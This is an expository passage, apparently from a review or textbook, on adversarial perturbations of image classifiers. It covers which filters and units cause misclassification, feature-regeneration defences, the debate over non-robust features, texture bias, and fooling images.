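A striped pattern changes the outputs of many filters at once, and some of those changes may not affect the label. Three properties of a filter are easy to confuse. A filter is sensitive if its output changes a lot when the image is perturbed. It is responsible for an error if the network would have given the right label had the filter's output not changed. Its responsibility is general if the same is true for other images and attacks.

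For small changes, calculus relates sensitivity to responsibility. Let s be the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival, and let aᵢ be the output of unit i in some layer. If the perturbation changes each output by Δaᵢ, then

$$\Delta s\approx\sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}\,\Delta a_i .$$

Sensitivity is the size of Δaᵢ, but the damage also depends on the slope ∂s/∂aᵢ, which measures how much the later layers rely on the unit. A small change in a unit with a steep slope can do much more harm than a large change in a unit whose slope is zero.

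An experimenter can show that filters are sensitive to a perturbation by recording their outputs with and without it. Showing that they are responsible for the damage requires an intervention, either restoring their clean outputs while the rest of the layer stays perturbed, or giving them their perturbed outputs while the rest stays clean. The experimenter also needs to repeat the test with the same number of other filters, since restoring a large part of any layer might help. To show that the result generalizes, the experimenter has to test it on new images and on attacks that weren't used to choose the filters.

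### Restoring half of the first layer

Borkar and colleagues ranked the first-layer filters of three networks by l-1 norm to decide which ones to repair. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per category, and added a universal perturbation with an l-infinity norm of at most 10. Then they removed the perturbation from the outputs of the top half of the filters and left the other half perturbed.

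| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on perturbed images | Top half of filters restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

When the perturbation passes through only the low-norm filters, each network's accuracy drops by just 2 percentage points. The same procedure also recovered most of the lost accuracy when applied to most of the deeper layers tested in CaffeNet and VGG-16.

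The ranking by norm matched the largest change in each filter's output well, so the norm predicts sensitivity. The evidence that high-norm filters cause the damage is weaker, because Borkar and colleagues report no test that restores a random half of the filters. Restoring any 48 of CaffeNet's 96 filters would give the later layers a lot of clean information. Filters with large weights also tend to carry the strongest signal from the photograph, so restoring them may help for that reason alone.

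### Repairing the outputs without the clean image

A defender does not have the clean photograph, so Borkar and colleagues train small add-on blocks, called feature regeneration units, to turn the perturbed outputs into ones the network can classify correctly. Each block has four convolutional layers and changes only the top half of one layer's channels. They add at most six blocks to a network and leave its own weights fixed. The training data include clean and perturbed images, with 2,000 synthetic perturbations made by blending 25 computed ones.

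Under attack, the defence raised CaffeNet's accuracy from 10.9% to 54.2% and ResNet-152's from 27.0% to 76.1%, close to their clean accuracies of 56.4% and 79%. It also worked against patterns made by methods not used in training. On an equal mix of clean images and images with Mopuri and Garg's pattern, CaffeNet kept 94.1% of its clean accuracy with the defence and 64.5% without it. For Khrulkov and Oseledets's pattern, the figures were 91.4% and 81.5%. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence did better, changing up to 42% of CaffeNet's labels even after further training against such attacks.

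A later test by other researchers was less favourable. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the defence on networks that averaged over 80% accuracy on clean images, using perturbations that aim at one chosen label. The defended networks gave the attacker's label to only 1.1% of the perturbed images, but they classified only 46.8% correctly.

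Repairing half of the channels in a few layers is evidently enough to block many attacks. That does not prove that choosing channels by l-1 norm gives the best half to repair, since blocks trained to repair a different half might work as well.

### Swapping every combination of channels

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, supply the missing kind of control. They run a clean image through the first convolutional layer and record its channels h, then do the same with the adversarial version to get h′. Next they choose a set Φ of channels and build a mixed layer:

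$$h^{\Phi}_i=\begin{cases}h'_i & \text{if } i\in\Phi\\ h_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Coppola and Lee run the mixture through the rest of the network and measure how far the class scores move and how much accuracy falls. They use only test images that the network classifies correctly when clean, so accuracy starts at 100%.

The perturbations came from Auto-PGD (APGD), the attack that Grabinski and colleagues used. Their size was limited to 8/255 for the colour images and 30% of the brightness range for the digits. With all channels perturbed, every network's accuracy fell to 0%.

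| Images | Network | First-layer channels | Largest reported effects of a partial swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | Four convolutional layers | 16 | Over 70 points with 7 channels |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 98 points with 3 channels |
| Imagenette, ten ImageNet categories | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | Over 50 points with 4 channels |

Coppola and Lee tested all 560 combinations of 3 channels from a 16-channel layer of ResNet-20. Most had little effect, but a handful nearly destroyed the network's accuracy, so some channels in this layer do far more damage than others.

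The most harmful single channel lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by only 19 points. Three separate effects of that size would add up to 57 points, well short of 98. This gap can arise without any complicated interaction between the channels, because a label changes only when the total change in the scores is large enough. Three changes that are each too small can still change the label together. For the same reason, one can't assign each channel a percentage of the errors. The ranking was still fairly stable, and the channels that did the most harm alone also did the most harm in groups of three.

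The two experiments are similar because both leave part of the layer clean and the rest perturbed. Borkar and colleagues in effect left only the low-norm half of the filters perturbed and found that this had little effect. In ResNet-20, most sets of 7 perturbed channels had large effects, although a few had almost none. If CaffeNet is similar, leaving a random half of its filters perturbed would usually do serious damage, which would mean the ranking by norm was useful. But the networks and attacks differ, so Borkar and colleagues' experiment still needs its own control.

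### Do the same channels matter under other attacks?

Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two more attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the network's gradients, and HopSkipJump uses only its outputs. Both reduced the network's accuracy to below 2% when applied to the whole image. But swapping three channels no longer reduced accuracy much, and it fell sharply only when almost all 16 channels were perturbed.

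This may be because both of these attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whereas Auto-PGD may use the whole limit. A perturbation that only just changes the label will usually fail once part of it is missing.

The effects on the class scores agree much better. The channel combinations that moved the scores most under one attack also moved them most under the other two, with very high correlations. The order of the channels therefore carries over from one attack to another, but the finding that three of them are enough to break the network does not. Coppola and Lee also tested only one network per dataset, so a second ResNet-20, trained from different random weights, might spread the damage more evenly.

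### Large kernels and batch normalisation

Coppola and Lee found that the more harmful channels tend to have kernels with a larger l-2 norm. They suggest that large weights enlarge the noise. Their plots show each channel once for every set size, up to 15 times, so the sample looks larger than it is. For ResNet-20 there are only 16 kernels to compare.

A large norm cannot by itself cause the damage. Suppose a filter is followed by a rectifier. If we multiply the filter's weights and its constant b by 10, and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by 10, the network still gives exactly the same answer to every image, even though the filter's norm and sensitivity are ten times as large. In the formula for Δs, the change grows tenfold and the slope shrinks tenfold, so Δs stays the same. The same objection applies to the l-1 ranking.

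In standard versions of ResNet-20 and EfficientNetV2, batch normalisation follows the first convolution and does something similar automatically. At test time it replaces a channel's output y with

$$\hat y=g\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation during training, and g and β are learned. Doubling a kernel doubles y, μ and σ, so ŷ stays the same. What matters after normalisation is how strongly the filter responds to the perturbation compared with how much its output varies over ordinary images. A filter for a pattern that is rare in photographs has a small σ, so dividing by σ amplifies any noise that matches it.

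A fairer ranking would use g‖w‖₁/σ, which accounts for the normalisation but still leaves out how later layers use the channel. Coppola and Lee's analysis of kernel norms does not consider this. The correlation they found may still be real, because many training procedures steadily shrink weights that the loss does not keep large, which could leave small kernels in channels the network hardly uses.

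### Mixtures that no image produces

Swapping channels can also create activations that don't occur in practice. ResNet-20's first layer turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 16,384 outputs. Before the rectifier, these outputs depend linearly on the image, so the outputs for real images lie in a subspace of at most 3,072 dimensions. A mixture of channels from two images almost certainly falls outside that subspace.

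Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example with two units in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose every natural pair of outputs lies inside a circle of radius r. Taking the first output from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from the centre. They prove that such exchanges eventually produce outputs outside the natural range unless, with few exceptions, that range is a box aligned with the axes. This is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. But it may activate a pathway that real inputs never use, in which case the cause of errors found in the experiment plays no part in real attacks.

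Distance from natural activations may be a poor basis for deciding which mixtures to discard. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this criterion on language models with planted pathways that stayed silent on all of the ordinary test sentences. Distance was a poor guide to which interventions worked through a planted pathway, and on one task the nearest-neighbour distance did worse than guessing. Holding later units within their natural range and measuring how much of the effect remained worked better, though it often missed pathways that only combined ordinary values in unusual ways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity, compared with about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B for one kind of intervention on one task.

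We can't infer a rate for convolutional networks from these numbers. Coppola and Lee's data are somewhat reassuring, though, because the hundreds of harmless triples are also unnatural mixtures, so being unnatural is evidently not enough to cause errors. Unnaturalness is less of a problem for the experiment by Borkar and colleagues, since an odd mixture could easily produce a wrong label by accident but would be very unlikely to produce the right one out of 1,000 for most images.

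### Units in the deeper layers

Restoring the first layer completely would undo any attack, because all noise has to pass through it, but that doesn't show that the noise begins to dominate there. Sun and colleagues measured how evenly activity spreads over the units of each layer in a ResNet-50. Universal perturbations made almost no difference in the early layers but concentrated the activity on fewer units in the deep ones. They also dominate the image in the later hidden layers, as they do in the class scores. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021) reports that, in those hidden layers, the activations for the perturbed image and for the perturbation alone have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (1 would mean the same direction). For perturbations made for a single image, the similarity is about 0.

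A unit's responsibility for a wrong label is easier to calculate near the output, because a class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. Each unit contributes its activation times its weight. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) ranks these units by how much an attack changed them and, separately, by how much they contributed to the wrong label. It concludes that the units that changed most also contributed most. However, a unit whose outputs are always large would rank high on both lists, so some agreement is expected.

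*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool for examining the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. The tool sorts the units by how much the product of activation and weight differs between the original class and the attacker's class, and it marks the part of the image each unit responds to most. In one example, an attack on CIFAR-10 images made the network classify planes as cars. Unit 476 responded to plane wheels in the clean images but not in the attacked ones. Unit 214, which normally responds to car wheels, began responding to plane wheels. When the attack made the network classify cars as planes, the two units swapped roles.

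The size of a unit's response can be misleading. Unit 403 contributed about the same amount before and after an attack that changed the classification from cat to dog, but the region it responded to moved from the cat's face to its feet. A ranking by total contribution would have missed this unit.

These are case studies of units and images that the researchers picked because they looked interesting. Li and colleagues did not restore units 476 and 214 to see whether the label returned to "plane". These two units rank highest, but 510 others also feed into the class scores, so the network might still give the wrong label with both restored.

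Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, define sensitivity differently, as the smallest change in a unit's output that would change the label. For a unit i in the last hidden layer, this is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\ell_y-\ell_{k}}{W_{i,k}-W_{i,y}},$$

where ℓ_y and ℓ_k are the scores of the correct class y and a wrong class k, and the Ws are the unit's weights for those classes. This measure takes the slope into account, but it leaves open whether any small change to the image could move the unit that far.

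To find out, they computed the class scores that would result from changing one unit by Δᵢ, then searched for a perturbed image with those scores. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, targeting the most sensitive unit succeeded on 98.1% of images, compared with 99.9% for ordinary projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, targeting one unit succeeded on 34.1%, and trying 16 units in turn raised this to 99.9%. The paper's title overstates this result, because the search only tries to match the scores. The perturbation can change every other unit too, so its success does not show that one unit caused the misclassification.

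In the pruning experiment, removing the most sensitive 20% of units lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. The network evidently needs these units for ordinary images too, so a defender cannot simply delete them.

### When the most responsive units are the wrong ones to repair

The most careful comparison of which units respond to noise and which cause the damage uses a different kind of noise and network. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, in a vision transformer that fills in hidden parts of a picture. They generated scenes whose true content they knew, added speckle, and reset selected units to the values they had without it. They measured how much of the lost quality this recovered, with quality defined as the correlation between the filled-in parts and the true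 scene.

| Units restored | Lost quality recovered |
|---|---|
| 36 units that respond selectively to speckle | −2.5% |
| 64 early units that speckle changes most | 29.1% |
| 64 early units with the largest change times slope | 44.7% |
| Three random sets of 64 early units | 0.2% to 5.1% |

The "early units" are all in one stage near the input, whereas the 36 selective units are spread across the network. Singh and Krishna therefore also compared equal numbers of units in deeper layers. Choosing units by change times slope recovered 18.8%, and choosing them by selectivity made the result slightly worse.

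They checked that the gain did not come merely from the size of the change. When they gave the 64 units clean activations from a different scene, scaled to make an equally large change, quality fell by a further 20.2% of the original loss. They also restored the 64 units while holding the selective ones at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the gain remained, so the units that respond most clearly to speckle contribute little to the recovery.

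The percentages were measured on speckle in a transformer, so they do not carry over to adversarial perturbations or to stripes in a convolutional network. Even within the same network, the choice of units did not carry over to a second task. When Singh and Krishna used the network to classify land cover, restoring the 64 units made no clear difference, and only restoring the whole stage helped.

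## Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

The training loss does not depend on what people can see. If a faint texture helps to separate cats from dogs, training strengthens the filters that respond to it, whether or not anyone has noticed it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, argues that ordinary photographs contain many such patterns and that adversarial perturbations work by altering them. Ilyas contrasted these patterns with a floppy ear in *Communications of the ACM*, because the ear still indicates a dog after a small change to every pixel. A change that small can hide a very faint pattern that indicates the class, or replace it with one that indicates another class.

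### Useful, robust and non-robust features

An invented example shows why training would rely on a fragile pattern. Suppose a classifier must separate dogs from cats using two measurements. Ear shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The strength of a faint texture averages +0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Either measurement alone classifies 97.7% of images correctly. If their errors are independent, the best weighted sum classifies 99.8% correctly, so a classifier that ignored the texture would make about ten times as many errors. The best weights are 4 for the ears and 200 for the texture (each average divided by its variance), because a faint signal needs a large weight to count as much as a strong one.

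If an attacker shifts both measurements by 0.06 against the correct class, a classifier that used only the ears would still be right for 97% of images. But the texture's average for dogs falls from +0.02 to −0.04, and because the combined classifier gives texture a weight of 200, its accuracy drops to 7%.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

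$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho,$$

for some positive ρ, which means that it correlates with the label. It is γ-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. In the example, ears and texture are equally useful, at 0.89. Under attack, the value for ears drops to 0.84 and the value for texture to −1.79, so the texture now points to the wrong class.

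For a feature that is just a weighted sum of pixels, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the effect of the attack exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

Here a is the vector of the feature's weights. Under an l-infinity limit, ‖a‖\* is the l-1 norm of the weights, and ‖a‖\_Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. A feature is therefore fragile if its weights are large compared with how much its output varies on ordinary images. This ratio is nearly the same as the one in the previous section for filters followed by batch normalisation.

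Goh looked for features that were both useful and fragile in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the main patterns of variation in the pictures as candidates. The fine, high-frequency patterns were the most fragile but also the least useful, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile. Adding up many weak, fragile patterns did produce a feature that was both. So did mixing a useful, robust pattern with a useless, fragile one, which raises a doubt about the definition, because everything useful in that mixture is robust.

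### Training on images that look mislabelled

The definition would be idle if photographs contained no such features. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features matched the labels:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a target label and use projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that makes the network give that label.
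3. Store the perturbed image under the target label. A person would see a picture of a bird with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network, from random weights, on these images only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an l-2 length of at most 0.5, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. That is about 2 brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly over the image. The target labels were random in one version of the experiment, and in the other each class took the label of the next one on the list, so every bird became a "cat" and every deer a "dog".

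| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks classified about half of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though almost none of their training images had a label that a person would accept. The ImageNet figures are less impressive than they look, because that subset groups 203 categories into nine classes, and 118 of the 203 are breeds of dog. Unless the test images were balanced across the classes, always answering "dog" would score about 58%.

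Shifted labels are a harder test because the visible content of the training images predicts their labels perfectly, with everything that looks like a bird labeled "cat". A network that learned this rule would label ordinary birds as cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images and the true label to 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network, which should have few fragile features to alter. With shifted labels, the new network followed what a person would see, giving the shifted label to 65.5% of test images and the true label to 5.8%.

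The result is easy to reproduce. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label version on five collections of medical images and beat chance on all of them. The new network reached 59% on tissue images in nine classes, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% in telling pneumonia from healthy lungs on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

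### Taking the fragile features out

If fragile features in the data cause the weakness, removing them should make an ordinary network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and looked at g(x), the outputs of its last hidden layer for a training image x. They then started from an unrelated training image and changed it by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

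The resulting image x\_r gets the label of x. It has the features that the robust network uses, while everything else in it comes from the unrelated image and so should not help predict the label. A second set, built in the same way with an ordinary network, serves as a control. The table gives accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set, with attacks limited by l-2 length.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
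|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, set built with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, set built with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images was enough for ordinary training to produce a fairly robust network, so the data clearly matter. But adversarial training produces a much more robust one, and the gap widens under other attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the network trained on the "robust" images kept 2.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 61.6%. They then used the network trained on the "robust" images to build another set of images, which looked much like those built with an ordinary network. Their explanation is that the network had learned fragile features again.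 A robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, so a new network can still learn the fragile ones from a training set that contains the robust feature.

This makes the experiment weak evidence that anyone can filter non-robust features out of a dataset. The main evidence that these features exist comes from the images with wrong labels.

### The argument and its critics

The new network does well on ordinary photographs, so it learned something from its training images that also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs. It cannot have learned this from the visible content of those images, which indicated either no particular label or a wrong one, so it must have learned it from the perturbations. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict labels in ordinary photographs, and since they fooled the original network, an attack can succeed by altering such patterns.

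The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test this. *A Discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports several successful replications and no failed ones. Two of the replications were by people who had started out sceptical. The researchers disagreed about what the results mean.

The claim that the visible content cannot have helped is open to doubt. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If labels are assigned at random, the feature's average is at first the same for every label. But a perturbation towards "cat" may raise it by 0.1, and a perturbation towards "dog" may lower it by 0.1. The images labelled "cat" then score slightly higher on average, and a new network can learn the robust feature from that small difference. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten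 linear features that he could prove to be robust. A linear classifier restricted to these features and trained on the random-label set got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. On the shifted-label set it got 6.8%, which is below chance.

Goh calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deeper network could pick up more. In the original paper, the new network still reached 25.2% when trained with random labels and perturbations from the adversarially trained network, although there should have been little but robust features to learn from. The random-label accuracies, including those for medical images, therefore overstate what fragile features can do alone. The shifted-label result doesn't have this problem, since any trace of the visible content would have pulled the network towards the wrong answers. It also addresses Goh's worry about mixed features. If only the useless part of a feature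 had flipped, the useful part would have taught the new network the wrong label.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and had it label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, with their wrong labels and no perturbations. A new network trained on this set classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the perturbed images are another case of this.

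In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept Wallace's description but not the objection. They suggest that the first network in Wallace's experiment may associate a green background with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network can learn from that horse to associate green with "frog", an association that often holds for real frogs. The new network thus learns a useful feature from the first, as their hypothesis requires. Their explanation seems right. Wallace shows that mistaken labels can teach useful features without any perturbation, but when the visible content contradicts the label, as with shifted labels, the useful information must come from elsewhere in the image.

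### Adversarial examples without useful features

A more damaging question is whether every adversarial perturbation contains such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that do not. Besides the target network f, he trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design from different random weights. His attack then minimises

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

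where t is the attacker's label and y the correct one. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. If a pattern really predicts label t in ordinary photographs, other networks have probably learned it too, so the second term steers the attack away from it.

The table compares this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent, both with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and shifted labels on CIFAR-10.

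| Measurement | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target network gives the attacker's label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained network gives it too | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the perturbed images: true label on test images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the perturbed images: shifted label on test images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool their target almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing about ordinary photographs. In the terms of the debate, the perturbations are bugs, meaning quirks of one set of weights with no counterpart in the data. They also weaken Wallace's account, because these labels also come from a trained network, yet its useful features do not pass to the new one.

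The column for the ordinary attack is also surprising, because the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse with their smaller l-2 attack. Whether training favors fragile features over robust ones therefore depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. His images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the images under perturbations of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. To fit a black image mislabelled "white", the network has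 to bend its decision boundary sharply around that image, which leaves other images close to the boundary.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant only that fixing the bugs would leave the useful fragile features in place, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also point out that the perturbations from which networks learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer, which fits their view that perturbations transfer because networks learn the same fragile features.

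Crawford and colleagues tried to count how many perturbations are of each kind. For every target network, they trained four others and measured how much a perturbation changed the average output of the four, relative to the difference between two ordinary images of the classes concerned. If the change was less than a tenth of that difference, the perturbation hardly affected any network but its target. On CIFAR-10, this was true of 40% of successful perturbations at a limit of 3/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255. Attacks seem to find bugs mainly when the limit is small. Most studies of structured noise use limits of about 10/255, at which an ordinary attack mostly alters things that other networks also respond to.

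The count relies on the assumption that a pattern shared by several networks is a pattern in the data. This is plausible but not certain, since networks with the same design and training might also share a quirk. A second test gives some support, because a property of dogs should survive a small rotation of the picture, while a quirk in one network's boundary might not. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured images with ordinary perturbations, 95% kept the attacker's label. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, 4% kept it and 86% went back to the original label.

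### Useful for what?

The definition counts a feature as "useful" if it helps predict the labels of one dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, think this is too narrow, because a network will also learn a meaningless mark if it is stamped on every picture of a class. They ask whether non-robust features also help with other kinds of training. In self-supervised training, a network learns from unlabelled images by solving another task, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, removing noise, or recognising two altered versions of one picture as the same. A simple linear classifier then tests how well the network's hidden features separate the classes.

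Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust training sets by matching hidden layers, then trained networks on them in four ways. They report accuracy as a fraction of what the same training achieves on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. The contrast is clearer on TinyImageNet, where the non-robust set gave 0.65 of normal accuracy when training used labels but only 0.14 in a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. The robust set gave 0.88 and 0.86. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that are specific to one way of training.

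This is consistent with the experiments with wrong labels, which were about prediction from labels, but it counts against the stronger reading that networks perceive a hidden but real side of the objects in a photograph. A floppy ear is worth representing for many purposes, which makes it a more substantial fact about dogs than a pattern that helps only when someone supplies the labels. One reason for the difference may be that a faint pattern makes up so little of the picture. A network that has to fill in missing pixels loses almost nothing by ignoring it, while a network that has to name the class can gain a lot from it.

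There are rival explanations for why networks are sensitive to faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is how networks pack features together. The next section covers this explanation.

None of these experiments used stripes or swirls, but they suggest why training would produce filters that are vulnerable to stripes, since a fine, regular texture can predict a label without anyone noticing. However, a random Gabor pattern is not aimed at any class, and most of the patterns in earlier sections had no dominant wrong label. These patterns may disturb many fragile features at once without imitating the full set that belongs to any one class.

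### Texture bias

The labels that networks tend to give structured noise, such as "window screen", "brain coral" and "shower curtain", are mostly for things that people can recognise by their texture. Convolutional networks are known to rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 about 22%. When they trained the same network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, it gave the shape about 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on images with several kinds of ordinary damage.

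Texture bias and non-robustness are different properties. A network has a texture bias if it tends to follow texture when texture and shape conflict, even though both are plainly visible, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin. A cue is non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse it. Textures can be very hard to reverse, since turning elephant skin into fur takes large changes to many pixels. A network could therefore rely entirely on coarse, high-contrast textures and still resist changes of 2 brightness levels. A network that relied on shape could be fragile if it located outlines from faint differences between neighbouring pixels.

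Texture bias makes certain mistakes more likely. A network that identifies window screens by their mesh doesn't need a window frame, so a faint mesh laid over a photograph of a cat provides much of the evidence it uses for that label. The reason such a faint mesh is enough has more to do with the size of the weights and the way small contributions add up than with texture bias.

### Confident labels for pictures of nothing

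Researchers have so far decided that a pattern "means nothing to people" largely by looking at their own images. The phrase also covers images that contain no object but that the network classifies as one with high confidence.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) made images of this sort in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes a population of images and keeps those that a network assigns to some class with more confidence than before. Changing pixels independently produced images like television static. These quickly reached 99.99% confidence for handwritten digits, but the method failed for most ImageNet categories. A second method built each image from a formula that favours smooth, repeating and symmetrical shapes. On ImageNet, half of its images reached at least 88% confidence. Most were bright abstract patterns. Regularity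 evidently helped here, as it does with procedural noise.

Such images are not rare. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough, then measured how many directions the samples varied in. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the samples varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions by the same measure.

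Salvatore and colleagues got a similar result with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. The images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in over 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and so did those it matched to a string of random letters. They conclude that almost any image lies close to one that the network would confidently assign to any chosen class, which would explain why small perturbations are enough to change its classification.

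Their numbers partly reflect the sampling. Random noise already varies in every direction, so samples that stay close to their starting points also vary in every direction. The result still shows that practically any patch of static is near an image the classifier confidently labels "cat". It is weaker evidence of how the set of such images is laid out around real photographs, where attacks take place.

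### What people can guess

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether the evolved images are meaningless to people. They showed volunteers 48 of the images by Nguyen and colleagues. For each image, the volunteers saw the network's label and one drawn at random from the other images, and guessed which was the network's. They were right 74% of the time, where chance is 50%, and 98% of the volunteers did better than chance. People also beat chance when choosing among all 48 labels, and with several other kinds of adversarial image.

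Some of this is easy to explain. The evolved "baseball" has curved red stitching on a white ground, so people who have to choose between "baseball" and an unrelated object will probably get it right, even though nobody would mistake the image for a photograph of a baseball. People could score 74% without seeing the labeled object in any image, either by knowing the answer for about half of the images and guessing on the rest, or by getting a weak hint from nearly every image.

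Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five experiments of their own for *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). Agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than the earlier paper suggested, and it depended on which images the experimenters picked and which alternatives they offered. They found no agreement for images made by some well-known methods. An image with stitching is easy to pair with "baseball" when the other choice is absurd, but much harder when the other choices have similar colours or shapes.

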